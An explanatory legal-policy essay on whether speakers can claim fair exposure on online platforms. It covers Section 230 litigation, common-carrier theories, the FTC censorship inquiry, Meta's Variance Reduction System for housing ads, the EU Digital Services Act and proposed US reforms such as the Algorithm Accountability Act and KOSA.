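A more specific promise can get a speaker past a motion to dismiss. Twitter banned Alex Berenson, a writer critical of Covid vaccines, in 2021. Berenson said that a Twitter vice president had given him assurances about his posts, and that the company had then violated both those assurances and its published strike system. In 2022 Judge William Alsup dismissed most of his suit but let the contract claim continue. Twitter settled and restored the account. Alsup's ruling follows the logic of *Barnes*, where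 the duty came from what Yahoo had said it would do. Goldman worries in *When It Comes to Section 230* that the Ninth Circuit's *Yolo* decision now lets almost any statement on a website serve as such a promise.

Most speakers have not received such a definite promise. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed another creator's contract claims against YouTube in May 2025 because he had not identified a specific promise that the company broke. Because platforms write their own terms, they can respond to suits like Berenson's by promising less.

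Donald Trump's lawsuits over his 2021 suspensions relied mainly on the First Amendment theory that had failed in *Prager*, and a judge dismissed the one against Twitter in 2022. After Trump returned to office, Meta, X and YouTube paid a total of about $60 million to settle. The settlements are poor evidence of what the law requires, because the companies had many other reasons to want good relations with a sitting president.

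### Treating platforms as common carriers

A common carrier is a business, such as a railway or telephone company, that must serve everyone who asks, on reasonable terms. In April 2021, Justice Thomas suggested that legislatures might treat some platforms as common carriers. He was writing in a case about Trump blocking critics on Twitter. The Court dismissed the case because Trump had left office.

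Thomas saw several similarities between large platforms and carriers. Large platforms present themselves as open to the public and carry messages between users. They are also hard to avoid, because a network becomes more valuable as more people join it, and a banned speaker cannot easily find the same audience elsewhere. Governments traditionally gave carriers privileges, including protection from some lawsuits, in return for a duty to serve everyone, but Section 230 gives platforms the protection without imposing that duty.

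Eugene Volokh, a law professor, worked out a narrower version that year in *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?* He distinguished between hosting a user's page, which included delivering its posts to people who had chosen to follow it, and recommending posts to others. He thought a law could probably require equal treatment in hosting without violating the First Amendment. The Supreme Court had let California require a shopping centre to admit people collecting signatures, and had let Congress require universities to admit military recruiters if they wanted federal money. But Volokh thought platforms should stay free to choose what they recommend, and he was unsure whether even the hosting rule was wise.

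This distinction weakens the case for using the common-carrier idea to secure fair exposure. A platform could carry Ruiz's reply on his page, deliver it to all his followers and still recommend it to nobody. A feed has to decide what each user sees first, whereas a telephone company connects each call separately and never has to rank callers. A duty to carry everyone gives no rule for that decision. Texas tried to supply one by requiring "equal access or visibility", and *Moody* shows how difficult that requirement is to defend.

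The Republican National Committee (RNC) tested the idea under an 1872 California statute that treats anyone who offers to carry "persons, property, or messages" for the public as a common carrier. TechFreedom (2025), a technology policy group, told the Ninth Circuit that the RNC was using an ancient law to control online speech. At oral argument, the RNC's lawyer accepted that a carrier may filter out harmful material but said these recipients had signed up for the emails. Judge Michelle Friedland replied that "spam is kind of in the eye of the beholder", according to Courthouse News.

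The RNC lost in the Ninth Circuit in January 2026. In *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), the judges doubted that the common-carrier statute applies to email, but decided the case on a narrower point. Google filters mail as a service to recipients, and the RNC did not use Gmail, so it was not a customer of Google as a carrier. The judges rejected a claim under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, California's main anti-discrimination law, for a similar reason. They also thought that a duty of care towards senders might deter useful spam filtering. The decision sets no precedent and does not mention Section 230. A court could not reject a claim by a creator with a YouTube account on the same ground, but the creator would still face the rest of the law that defeated Prager.

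### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On February 20, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, opened an inquiry into what it called censorship by technology platforms. Casper (2025) reported in *FTC to Investigate Big Tech’s Content Moderation Practices for ‘Censorship’* that critics saw the inquiry as another attempt by the Trump administration to control online speech. The agency asked the public for examples and received more than 3,000 comments.

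The FTC's theory avoids some of the speakers' problems. A business deceives consumers if it describes its service one way and runs it another, whatever it sells. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in August 2026, "Whatever your policies are, you have to follow them." Since the claim would concern a platform's own statements, Section 230 would be a weaker defense than it was against Prager. YouTube's statement about applying its rules to everyone equally came too late for the *Divino* creators, but it could help the FTC if the agency found that YouTube treated a later video differently because of its maker's politics.

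Insurance Journal's *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (2026) reported on August 31 that the FTC was in the final stages of preparing a possible lawsuit against YouTube over bans and demotions. Some of the agency's career staff privately disagreed with bringing the case. No suit appears to have followed by early December, and the inquiry has not yet led to a ruling that any platform broke the law.

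The FTC has had more success with advertising agencies. It accused several of agreeing not to place ads beside certain kinds of content and proposed a settlement order. Ferguson said the agreement discriminated against ideas that fell below a shared "floor", according to The Verge Today. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, said it did not work with the agencies that signed and did not consider politics in its ratings. The order concerns an alleged agreement among competitors, so it offers little guidance on how a single platform may rank posts.

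The magazine Reason objects that the inquiry intrudes on editorial choices protected by the First Amendment, and that platforms could legally favor one political side. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The New Jawboning* (2026) argues that the administration is using federal agencies to press private companies over speech after promising to end such pressure. (Jawboning means influencing a company through threats or persuasion instead of law.) Both objections are strong if the FTC picks its targets by their politics, but weaker if it can show that YouTube broke a definite promise. A promise to treat everyone equally is hard to test because people who disagree about politics also disagree about which videos are alike.

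### Advertisements for homes, jobs and colleges

An online advertisement reaches its audience in two stages. The advertiser chooses who may see it, for example adults in Chicago, and the platform's software then selects which of those people see it. Either stage can exclude people by race or sex.

Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested the second stage in *Discrimination through Optimization* by buying Facebook job ads with the same target audience. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Facebook's software produced these differences by predicting who would respond to each ad and delivering it accordingly.

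Three lawsuits have tested whether Section 230 protects the platform in such cases. Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled Hispanic single mother in New York, said that when she and a white friend searched for housing on Facebook side by side, using the same criteria, the friend saw more ads for homes in the areas Vargas wanted. The Ninth Circuit let her suit continue in *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), an unpublished decision. The court treated Facebook as a co-developer under *Roommates.com* because it had built the tools that let advertisers exclude groups protected by housing law.

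Samantha Liapes, 48, said Facebook did not show her insurance ads because of her age and sex. A California appeals court ruled for her at the same early stage in September 2023. It found she had adequately alleged that Facebook knew insurers were choosing their audiences by age and sex, and it compared Facebook's system to the menus on *Roommates.com*, The Verge Today reported. Liapes sued under the Unruh Act, as the creators in *Divino* had done unsuccessfully. They had challenged what YouTube did with their videos, whereas she challenged a system that sorted customers by age and sex.

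*Equal Rights Center v. Meta* goes furthest, because it concerns the platform's own choice of audience. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, alleged in its *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges to Black users, while white users are more likely to get ads for public and nonprofit colleges. Judge Yvonne Williams refused to dismiss the case in 2025. According to the center's *Behind the Scenes*, she rejected Meta's Section 230 defense and all its other arguments. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, notes that she called the alleged steering "archetypal" discrimination. As in *Vargas* and *Liapes*, the plaintiff still has to prove its case.

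### How Meta's Variance Reduction System works

The US Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads in 2022 and settled the same day. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes as the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time. The more important term required Meta to build software, the Variance Reduction System, that changes who sees a housing ad while the ad is running. It works as follows:

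1. The advertiser chooses a permitted audience, such as adults who live near a flat. Meta calculates the makeup of this eligible audience by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity, counting ad views and not people.
2. Once enough people have seen the ad, Meta does the same for its actual audience. Meta estimates race from surnames and places of residence, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.
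3. It calculates the variance, which is the share of views that would have to move from one group to another for the two audiences to match.
4. Ads compete in an automatic auction for each space in a feed. Meta raises or lowers the housing ad's value in these auctions so that groups it has under-reached see it more often.
5. It keeps measuring and adjusting until the campaign ends.

The variance for a set of groups is:

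Variance = ½ × Σ |actual share − eligible share|

Suppose women make up half the eligible audience for an ad for a flat but get only 380 of its first 1,000 views. The actual shares are 38% women and 62% men, each 12 percentage points from the eligible share, so the variance is ½ × (12% + 12%), or 12%. If women get 420 of the next 1,000 views, their overall share rises to 40% and the variance falls to 10%. They would need 620 of those 1,000 views to bring it to zero.

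The settlement required a certain share of housing ads to stay within a given variance. For sex, about 92% had to be within 10%. The table shows the targets and results for estimated race or ethnicity in one reporting period, as checked by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

| Variance by estimated race or ethnicity | Target share of ads | Meta's result |
|---|---|---|
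| 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| 5% or less | 56.8% | 58.8% |

Meta therefore narrowly met its targets, but nearly one ad in five still had a variance above 10%. Guidehouse recalculated the figures and found no difference from Meta's. This agreement is better evidence of correct arithmetic than of accurate data, because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied and had to use synthetic data to examine how sensitive the results were to the sampling, the noise and the estimates of race.

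The measure also compares shares, not totals. If 1,000 men and 500 women see an ad, Meta could bring the variance to zero by showing it to 500 more women or to 500 fewer men, but the second method would not help anyone looking for a flat.

Court oversight ran through June 2026, according to Next TV's *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight*. Meta also said it would extend the system to ads for jobs and credit. It did not include ads for colleges, and the Equal Rights Center is now suing over that gap.

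### Why the method does not fit ordinary posts

Several things made unequal exposure easier to regulate here. Civil rights laws already forbid discrimination in housing, so the government did not have to invent a standard of fairness. The audience the advertiser chose served as a baseline for measuring delivery. Advertising also gets less First Amendment protection than other speech. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting job ads into separate columns for men and women, although sorting ads is an editorial choice. Meta also agreed to the system in a settlement, so no court had to decide whether the government could have imposed it.

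A platform could easily apply the same technique to posts, because a multiplier on a post's score works much like one on an ad's value. But it would do little for Ruiz, because the system balances the mix of people who see an item, not the number. If his 50 viewers have the same mix of sexes and races as Dana's 5,000, the variance between the two audiences is zero, although hers is a hundred times larger.

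Ruiz would need a different target, such as showing his reply to everyone who saw the accusation. A platform could adopt that rule voluntarily, and it might be a good one. But a law requiring it would closely resemble the right-of-reply law that the Supreme Court struck down in *Tornillo*. Matching audiences by race or sex would also make many posts less useful. For example, a post in Spanish should mostly reach people who read Spanish, and this doesn't deprive anyone of housing.

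### The European duty to explain a demotion

European Union law gives speakers a right to know why a platform restricted them, which is more modest than a right to fair exposure. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a hosting service to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their content. The statement must describe the measure and its duration, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the legal or contractual basis, and how to challenge the decision.

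Article 17 requires an explanation only if the platform acted because it considered the content illegal or contrary to its terms. If X demoted Ruiz's reply as suspected spam, it would have to tell him. It would not have to explain a low ranking that resulted from the model predicting few reactions, even though the reply might reach just as few people.

Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic with a paid account on X, was the first to win a ruling on whether speakers can demand fair exposure. In October 2023 he posted an article that criticized a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse. X's automated system for detecting such abuse restricted his whole account in response. His name stopped appearing as a suggestion, his posts vanished from search results, and people who did not follow him no longer saw them in their feeds. X did not tell him about these restrictions, often called shadow banning,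 and he learned of them from other users.

Mekić sued without a lawyer under a European procedure for small claims. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) held that restricting an account also restricts the visibility of each post in it, so Article 17 applied. X pointed to three messages it had sent him, but the court found that receipt of one was unproven and that none contained what the law requires. It also rejected X's argument about the huge number of posts it handles, because the Act places heavier duties on large platforms.

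His remedy was small. The court refused to declare that X had broken Article 17, since by then he knew the reasons and had claimed no harm from the breach. It ordered X to give him a proper point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay, and awarded him $1.87, part of his subscription fee. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes this as the first award of damages under the Act, but the court based it on breach of contract. X had relied on terms that let it withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason, but the court held those terms unfair under EU consumer law and ignored them. American creators have no such protection, and the discretion that YouTube reserved for itself was enough to defeat the last claim in *Divino*.

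Mekić learned more through European data protection law, which lets people see the personal data a company holds about them. A court ordered X to give him access, and Leiden University (2025), where he was a doctoral student, reported that the two sides returned to court for an appeal. X had given him notes from its internal moderation system but blacked out large parts as trade secrets.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reviewed the full notes section by section. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), X could hide employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, which might help people running bots. It could not hide the labels its software had attached to the account, because it had not explained how showing them to this one user would let anyone evade its systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026) dates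 the ruling to April 14, 2026, two and a half years after X imposed the restriction, which it had long since lifted.

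## Proposals and laws that assign responsibility differently

Danny Mekić could demand reasons from X because EU lawmakers gave platforms duties, in addition to a rule about when people can sue them. Most American proposals would instead limit or remove Section 230's protection from lawsuits. Lawfare, a legal publication, counted ten bills to amend or repeal Section 230 in the first few months of the Congress that opened in January 2025. None of the American bills described below appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in January will lapse.

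| Design | What makes a platform responsible | Who enforces it | What platforms would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal Section 230 | Ordinary law on defamation, negligence and so on | Anyone with a claim | Delete posts when someone complains |
| Remove the shield from recommendations | A personalized recommendation that contributed to an injury | Injured people | Recommend established publishers and safe subjects |
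| Duty of care for algorithms | Carelessness that led to a foreseeable physical injury | Injured people | Test more, and keep risky subjects out of feeds |
| Duties toward minors | Missing or unreasonable safeguards | The FTC and state attorneys general | Check ages and change teenagers' settings |
| User choice | Failing to offer another feed | Usually the FTC | Add a switch and leave the default alone |
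| EU model | Keeping illegal content up after learning of it, or failing to manage risks | Courts for the first, regulators for the second | Answer complaints, publish risk reports and add a switch |

### Repeal on a fixed date

The simplest bill is the *Sunset Section 230 Act*, which Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced in December 2025 with eight colleagues from both parties. The bill would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law.

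Senator Graham's office (2025) argued that victims of online blackmail and their families cannot sue the companies whose services the criminals used. This is a fair description when the complaint is about what a stranger posted, but it overstates Section 230's protection, because K.G.M. and others have overcome it by suing over how platforms are designed.

If Section 230 were repealed, a plaintiff would still need a claim under some other law, proof of causation, and enough fault to satisfy the First Amendment. Ruiz could sue a platform that kept Dana's post up after he called, as Zeran tried to do. The small neighborhood forum would face the same suit without its best chance of an early dismissal, so its owner would have even more reason to delete any post that drew a complaint.

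The bill also changes other laws that refer to Section 230. It removes the rule that American courts must refuse to enforce a foreign defamation judgment against a platform if the judgment is inconsistent with Section 230. It also removes passages in two federal laws, on sexually explicit images and online drug sales, that let a service delete material without being treated as having selected or altered the rest. Only services that delete material need those passages, so removing them brings back, to a small extent, the problem Prodigy had in 1995, when moderating its message boards exposed it to liability for what remained.

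The two-year delay gives Congress time to write a replacement and gives platforms a reason to bargain. Representative Harriet Hageman, a Republican, used the same method in a House bill that would end the section after December 31, 2026. According to LegisLetter's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act*, the bill had no cosponsors and was still in committee in April. Graham and Durbin complain that platforms leave too much up, but Hageman thinks they take down too much conservative speech. Public Knowledge's *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress* explains that this is why she wants to protect platforms only when they remove unlawful material. A deadline would force Congress to act, but it wouldn't settle which complaint the replacement should address.

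### Removing the shield from recommendations

A narrower design keeps the shield for hosting and removes it for recommending, which is close to what the US government argued in *Gonzalez*. Four House Democrats proposed this in the *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021*. Paragraph (c)(1) would not protect a platform if:

1. the platform knew or should have known that it was making a personalized recommendation of the material, or made one recklessly, and
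2. the recommendation "materially contributed to a physical or severe emotional injury to any person".

The first condition would excuse hardly anyone, because a company that runs a personalized feed can rarely deny knowing that it is recommending the material. The company does not have to know that the material is dangerous. The second condition limits the bill more. The family of the teenager who copied the stunt would meet it, but Ruiz would not if he lost only customers. The bill creates no new right to sue, so the family would still have to prove negligence under state law.

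The bill exempts results from a user's own search, companies that supply internet infrastructure, and services with five million or fewer monthly users in at least three of the previous twelve months. It doesn't exempt chronological feeds. It defines a personalized algorithm as one that relies on "information specific to an individual", and a list of the accounts someone follows arguably fits that description. A platform that stopped ranking posts by prediction and showed the newest first might therefore still have been covered.

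Eugene Volokh told a House subcommittee that the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act would sharply limit immunity for recommendations such as YouTube's. The Volokh Conspiracy's *§ 230 and the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act* reproduces his testimony. EFF called the bill an attempt at government control of speech. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, according to Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker*.

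Representative Jim McGovern took up the idea again in September 2026 with the Big Tech Accountability Act. Malter's *Rep. Jim McGovern Introduces Big Tech Accountability Act to Protect Americans’ Privacy* (2026) presented the bill as a way to hold companies accountable for amplifying disinformation and violence. Skeete's *Big Tech Accountability Act*, a short guide for teenagers, explains that the bill would remove Section 230's protection when a platform's algorithm targets people with harmful content or the platform profits from that content. The bill would also set a prison term of up to five years for knowingly spreading false information about elections, health or government services. That provision would be very hard to defend in court, because the First Amendment protects many false statements.

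### A duty of care for the algorithm

Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Algorithm Accountability Act* in November 2025. The bill would regulate how platforms build and run their algorithms. Public Knowledge traces it to the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

A platform would have to "exercise reasonable care" in designing, training, testing and operating a recommendation algorithm to prevent bodily injury or death that it could reasonably foresee and that was at least partly attributable to the algorithm. An injured user, or anyone a user injured, could sue in federal court for compensatory and punitive damages. The platform could not use its terms of service to force the case into private arbitration.

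The duty would not apply to chronological sorting, to services with fewer than a million registered users, or to sites mainly for shopping, reviews, music, news or sports. It would also not apply to the first set of search results. If the teenager in the example feed searched for "rooftop stunts", the platform would owe no duty over that first list, but it would once the teenager moved on to other videos. This line is more workable than the one in *Anderson*, though a court would still need records of what the teenager clicked.

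The *Algorithm Accountability Act One Pager* (2025) from Senator Kelly's office compares platforms with manufacturers, which have to answer for designs that foreseeably cause harm, and describes the bill as clarifying that Section 230 does not prevent a duty of care. The bill's wording goes further, providing that (c)(1) "shall not apply to a provider" that violates the duty, without limiting this to claims about the algorithm. Under a literal reading, a platform that was careless toward the teenager would also lose Section 230's protection against Ruiz. A judge would also need evidence of how carefully a platform acted to decide whether it violated the duty, so Section 230 would seldom end one of these suits early.

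Another clause prevents "the Commission" from enforcing the duty because of a user's viewpoint. However, private plaintiffs would bring the suits that the bill creates, and the clause does not restrict judges or juries. This matters most in cases like Buffalo, where the posts were dangerous because of the opinions they expressed. The families there might have lost under this bill anyway, since they would have had to show that the shooting was foreseeable. K.G.M. might also have gained little, because courts often read "bodily injury" to exclude depression.

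Representatives Mike Kennedy, a Republican, and April McClain Delaney, a Democrat, filed an identical House bill three days later, according to KJZZ's *Sen. Kelly's bill would target social media algorithms that promote violence, extremism* (2025). The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *Algorithm Accountability Act* still listed the Senate bill's status as introduced.

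### The KIDS Act and the Kids Online Safety Act

Congress has made more progress on bills limited to minors. On June 29, 2026, the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117, under an expedited procedure that requires support from two-thirds of those voting. The bill combines many proposals, including the House version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).

The Senate version of KOSA, sponsored by Marsha Blackburn, is stricter than the House version. A committee approved it on August 5 (Campbell, 2026, *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that three other child-safety measures advanced the same day and that several senators had called the House package "toothless". The full Senate does not appear to have voted on either bill by early December.

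| | House KIDS Act | Senate KOSA, as introduced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address certain harms | Use "reasonable care" in creating any design feature, to prevent and reduce certain harms |
| Harms | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception | A longer list that adds eating disorders, depression, anxiety and compulsive use |
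| Recommendations | Personalized recommendations count as a design feature, and platforms must offer controls over features that encourage compulsive use | Minors can switch off personalized recommendations and see posts in chronological order |

The text in the Congressional Record (2026) defines a personalized recommendation system as one that ranks content using a user's personal information, but it excludes systems that use only language, age, or city or town. The definition would therefore not cover a platform that pushed Dana's post to everyone in Ruiz's town because they lived there. Neither list of harms mentions dangerous stunts. A teenager who could not stop watching until three in the morning would have a better claim to protection under the Senate's list.

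A company could satisfy the House bill's "reasonable policies" standard by keeping a sensible written policy and following it, even if its feed still harmed some children. The Senate bill's duty of "reasonable care" would require the company to design the feed carefully. An industry source told Roll Call for *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) that companies know the House standard better and regard the duty of care as less tested. Critics of the duty of care say it would lead platforms to remove large amounts of protected speech. Blackburn has said she will not accept a bill that lacks a duty of care.

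The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce either bill. According to Lawfare's tracker, the Senate version of KOSA expressly leaves the meaning of Section 230 unchanged. A platform could therefore argue that an enforcement action over its ranking treats it as a publisher, as platforms now argue in lawsuits brought by families.

Senator Maria Cantwell warned that the House bill would let companies get cases like those in New Mexico and California thrown out. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that the bill would preserve state tort and product liability law and let states pass stronger protections. These provisions ease the concern somewhat and should also leave room for state laws on minors' feeds. But a company could still tell a jury that it had followed the policies Congress asked for, and the jury might count that in the company's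 favor.

The House and Senate bills would probably lead platforms to check more users' ages. The House version of KOSA applies when a company "should have known" that someone was a minor, but it states that it does not require age verification. Joe Mullin of EFF argued in an article republished by Techdirt that companies facing this legal risk will check everyone. This is likely at least for large platforms, though they can already estimate many users' ages from data they have.

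Supporters of online-safety legislation have also looked to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported on November 17 that an amendment to the Senate's defense bill contained a proposal by Durbin and Josh Hawley on child sexual exploitation. The proposal, which is separate from the KIDS Act and KOSA, would let victims sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. It wouldn't help the family of a teenager hurt by copying a stunt. Durbin, who retires in January, urged Congress to pass the defense bill before the session closes.

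### Letting users choose

Another approach leaves the default feed alone but lets users opt out of it. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act would require large platforms to offer a feed that ranks posts without using data about the user, except data the user supplied for that purpose, such as a search term or a list of accounts to follow. The Senate passed a version 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of an earlier package of children's online safety bills, but the House did not take up the package before that Congress ended.

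Users could also bring their own software, often called middleware, to filter or reorder what a platform sends them. Paragraph (c)(2)(B) of Section 230 already protects companies that supply the technical means to restrict access to material. Ethan Zuckerman, a professor who studies the internet, sued Meta to confirm that this protection covered a browser tool that would empty a user's Facebook newsfeed by unfollowing everyone. A federal judge dismissed the suit in November 2024 because Zuckerman had not yet built the tool.

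Even if the law protects such software, a platform can block its access. A 2025 House bill known as Sammy's Law would require large platforms to give access to safety software that a parent or teenager chooses. This access creates a privacy problem because software that reads a teenager's messages also reads what their friends have written.

User choice is easier to defend under the First Amendment than a duty of care because the government doesn't decide which posts are harmful. It also matches Section 230's stated aim of maximizing user control. But it only works if people use it, and a teenager who cannot stop watching late at night is unlikely to open the settings and choose a duller feed. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts it had led them to, so switching it off may not undo the default feed's earlier effects.

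### Would liability silence lawful speech?

Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford who once worked as a lawyer for Google, made the best-known case against liability for recommendations in *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A platform that ranks billions of posts can't judge each one accurately.
2. If it can be liable for amplifying a harmful post but not for holding back a harmless one, it will hold back anything doubtful.
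3. On a service where people find most posts through the feed, exclusion from the feed does much of the damage of removal.
4. American courts treat burdens on speech with much the same suspicion as bans, so the government can't avoid the First Amendment by restricting a post's reach instead of its existence.

An invented example shows why the second step is plausible. Suppose a platform has a million videos, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would withhold 950 dangerous videos and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95% of the withheld videos would be harmless. If each dangerous video in the feed costs the platform $10,000 in expected claims, and each harmless video it withholds costs $1 in advertising, the filter saves $9.5 million and costs less than $20,000, so the platform would use it. The makers of the harmless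 videos would bear most of the loss from withholding them, and they could rarely sue.

Public Knowledge makes the same prediction about the Curtis–Kelly bill and adds that platforms already moderate marginalized communities too heavily. It prefers disclosure rules that let researchers study the algorithms, and consumer-protection rules against manipulative design. Keller was also more open to rules that do not depend on what a post says, such as privacy law or a limit on how fast any post can spread.

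The bills' supporters reply that under the present rule, a platform that pays nothing when its feed foreseeably injures someone has little financial reason to prevent the injury. "Over and over again, these companies refuse to take responsibility," Kelly said in a statement that KJZZ quoted. Senator Durbin's office, in *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), similarly accused the companies of putting profits over people. Advertisers and bad publicity give companies some reason to act, but the Meta litigation supports the senators. According to EPIC, Meta's own research had identified risks to minors, and the company accepted daily time limits only after judges had let the states' claims reach trial.

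The reply is strongest where a platform can reduce the danger without judging individual posts. Meta can turn off notifications at night without deciding which ones are harmful. If a platform gives "watch to end" less weight when it ranks videos for teenagers, it changes every video's score by the same formula. Keller's objection is strongest where a platform can avoid liability only by guessing which lawful videos someone might imitate. A duty of reasonable care reduces that problem a little because it doesn't require a perfect filter, but a company won't know what a jury considers reasonable until after the trial.

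### What happened after FOSTA

The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2018, known as FOSTA, is the only major exception Congress has made to Section 230's immunity so far. It allows certain civil claims and state prosecutions against platforms over sex trafficking. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution.

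Platforms reacted before FOSTA took effect. Within days of the Senate vote in March 2018, Craigslist closed its American personals section, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Most of the section's users had nothing to do with trafficking.

FOSTA's new powers led to few cases. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2021 that prosecutors had brought only one case under the law's new criminal provision in about three years. The FBI had seized Backpage, lawmakers' main concern, several days before the president signed FOSTA, and prosecutors had charged its operators under older laws. The auditors also reported that the online sex trade had moved to sites abroad, which made it harder for police to gather evidence.

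The Ninth Circuit read the exception narrowly in *Doe v. Reddit* (2022). The plaintiffs argued that Reddit had hosted sexual images of children and profited from them. The court held that they had to show Reddit itself had knowingly taken part in trafficking, and that deliberately ignoring the material was not enough.

In 2020 Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf published a survey of sex workers for the advocacy group Hacking//Hustling. About 72% of the 98 people who answered online said their finances had become less stable after FOSTA, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for sex workers in general. A 2024 bill listed in Lawfare's tracker would have ordered an official study of such effects, including the loss of sites that workers had used to screen clients, but it never passed.

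FOSTA supports Keller's prediction that companies will remove lawful material to avoid liability. It also suggests that an exception can have this effect while helping victims little, because companies respond to the worst reading of a law and courts may later adopt a milder one. But FOSTA is an imperfect guide to recommendations, because Craigslist could close its personals section and keep most of its business, while TikTok depends on its feed. Large platforms would be more likely to recommend more selectively than to stop recommending, which would favor broadcasters and well-known creators over someone with 50 followers. The Hawley–Durbin proposal resembles FOSTA most closely, since it also concerns sexual exploitation and reaches companies that facilitate it.

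### The European model

The EU's Digital Services Act separates immunity for what users post from duties about how a platform runs. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for a user's illegal content if it does not know about the content, or if it acts quickly to remove the content once it knows. For damages claims, the host also loses protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Article 6 is close to the old American rule for bookshops, which *Zeran* rejected for websites.

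The Act is designed to avoid the problems Wilkinson described. It forbids governments to require general monitoring of everything users post. A host also doesn't lose immunity merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, which addresses the problem Prodigy faced. A complaint establishes knowledge only if a careful host could see that the content was illegal without a detailed legal examination. If Ruiz reports Dana's accusation, the platform may have no way of knowing whether the bread is contaminated, so his complaint might not establish knowledge.

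Other articles apply even when all the content is lawful:

- Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommendation systems use, why some matter more than others, and how users can change them.
- Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks their services create, including risks to minors, public health and elections. They must consider how their recommendation systems contribute.
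- Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, for example by testing and changing their algorithms.
- Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling.

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Users harmed by a breach may also seek compensation in national courts, but they have to prove the loss.

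This division suits the evidence about algorithms better than lawsuits do. A regulator can act on the risk to all users, even though a family may never be able to prove that a feed caused its child's injury. But the regulator has to decide how much a platform must reduce a risk, and a platform eager to comply may suppress lawful posts for the same reasons Keller gave in discussing lawsuits.

### European courts on hosts' immunity

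In a 2021 ruling on YouTube, the EU's Court of Justice held that recommending videos based on users' preferences does not by itself show that a host knows about a particular illegal video. The court was applying an older directive with nearly the same immunity. European law therefore reaches a result similar to *Force*, though for different reasons, and a platform that recommends a video usually keeps its immunity until it learns that the video is illegal.

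A more recent decision restricts that immunity considerably. In August 2018, someone used a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia to post an advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The facts resemble those of *Barnes*, except that Russmedia acted promptly.

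The Court of Justice ruled in *Russmedia* on December 2, 2025 that the company shared responsibility under the EU's data protection law for the personal data in the advertisement, even though it had removed the advertisement quickly. The company could not use a host's immunity to escape that law. Before publishing, it had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, and check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's consent.

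The ruling concerned a marketplace and the older directive, so its effect on social media is uncertain. The court relied partly on terms that let Russmedia reuse advertisements for its own purposes, and many social platforms have similar terms. If the same duty covers ordinary posts, a platform would have to examine them before anyone complained, although EU law bans general monitoring requirements. Large companies could automate much of this, and small ones might stop accepting anonymous posts. Techdirt argued in June 2026 that Europe's courts were making it impossible to develop the European platforms that politicians there want.

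### Enforcement so far

The largest platforms have had to follow the Digital Services Act since August 2023. They have published risk assessments and outside audits, and have added feeds that do not use profiling. Regulators have been slower to establish that any recommendation system breaks the rules.

In January 2025, the European Commission ordered X to hand over internal documents about its algorithm and to keep records of future changes. A year later, it widened its investigation to cover X's switch to a Grok-based ranking system. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, none of which concerned what the algorithm showed people.

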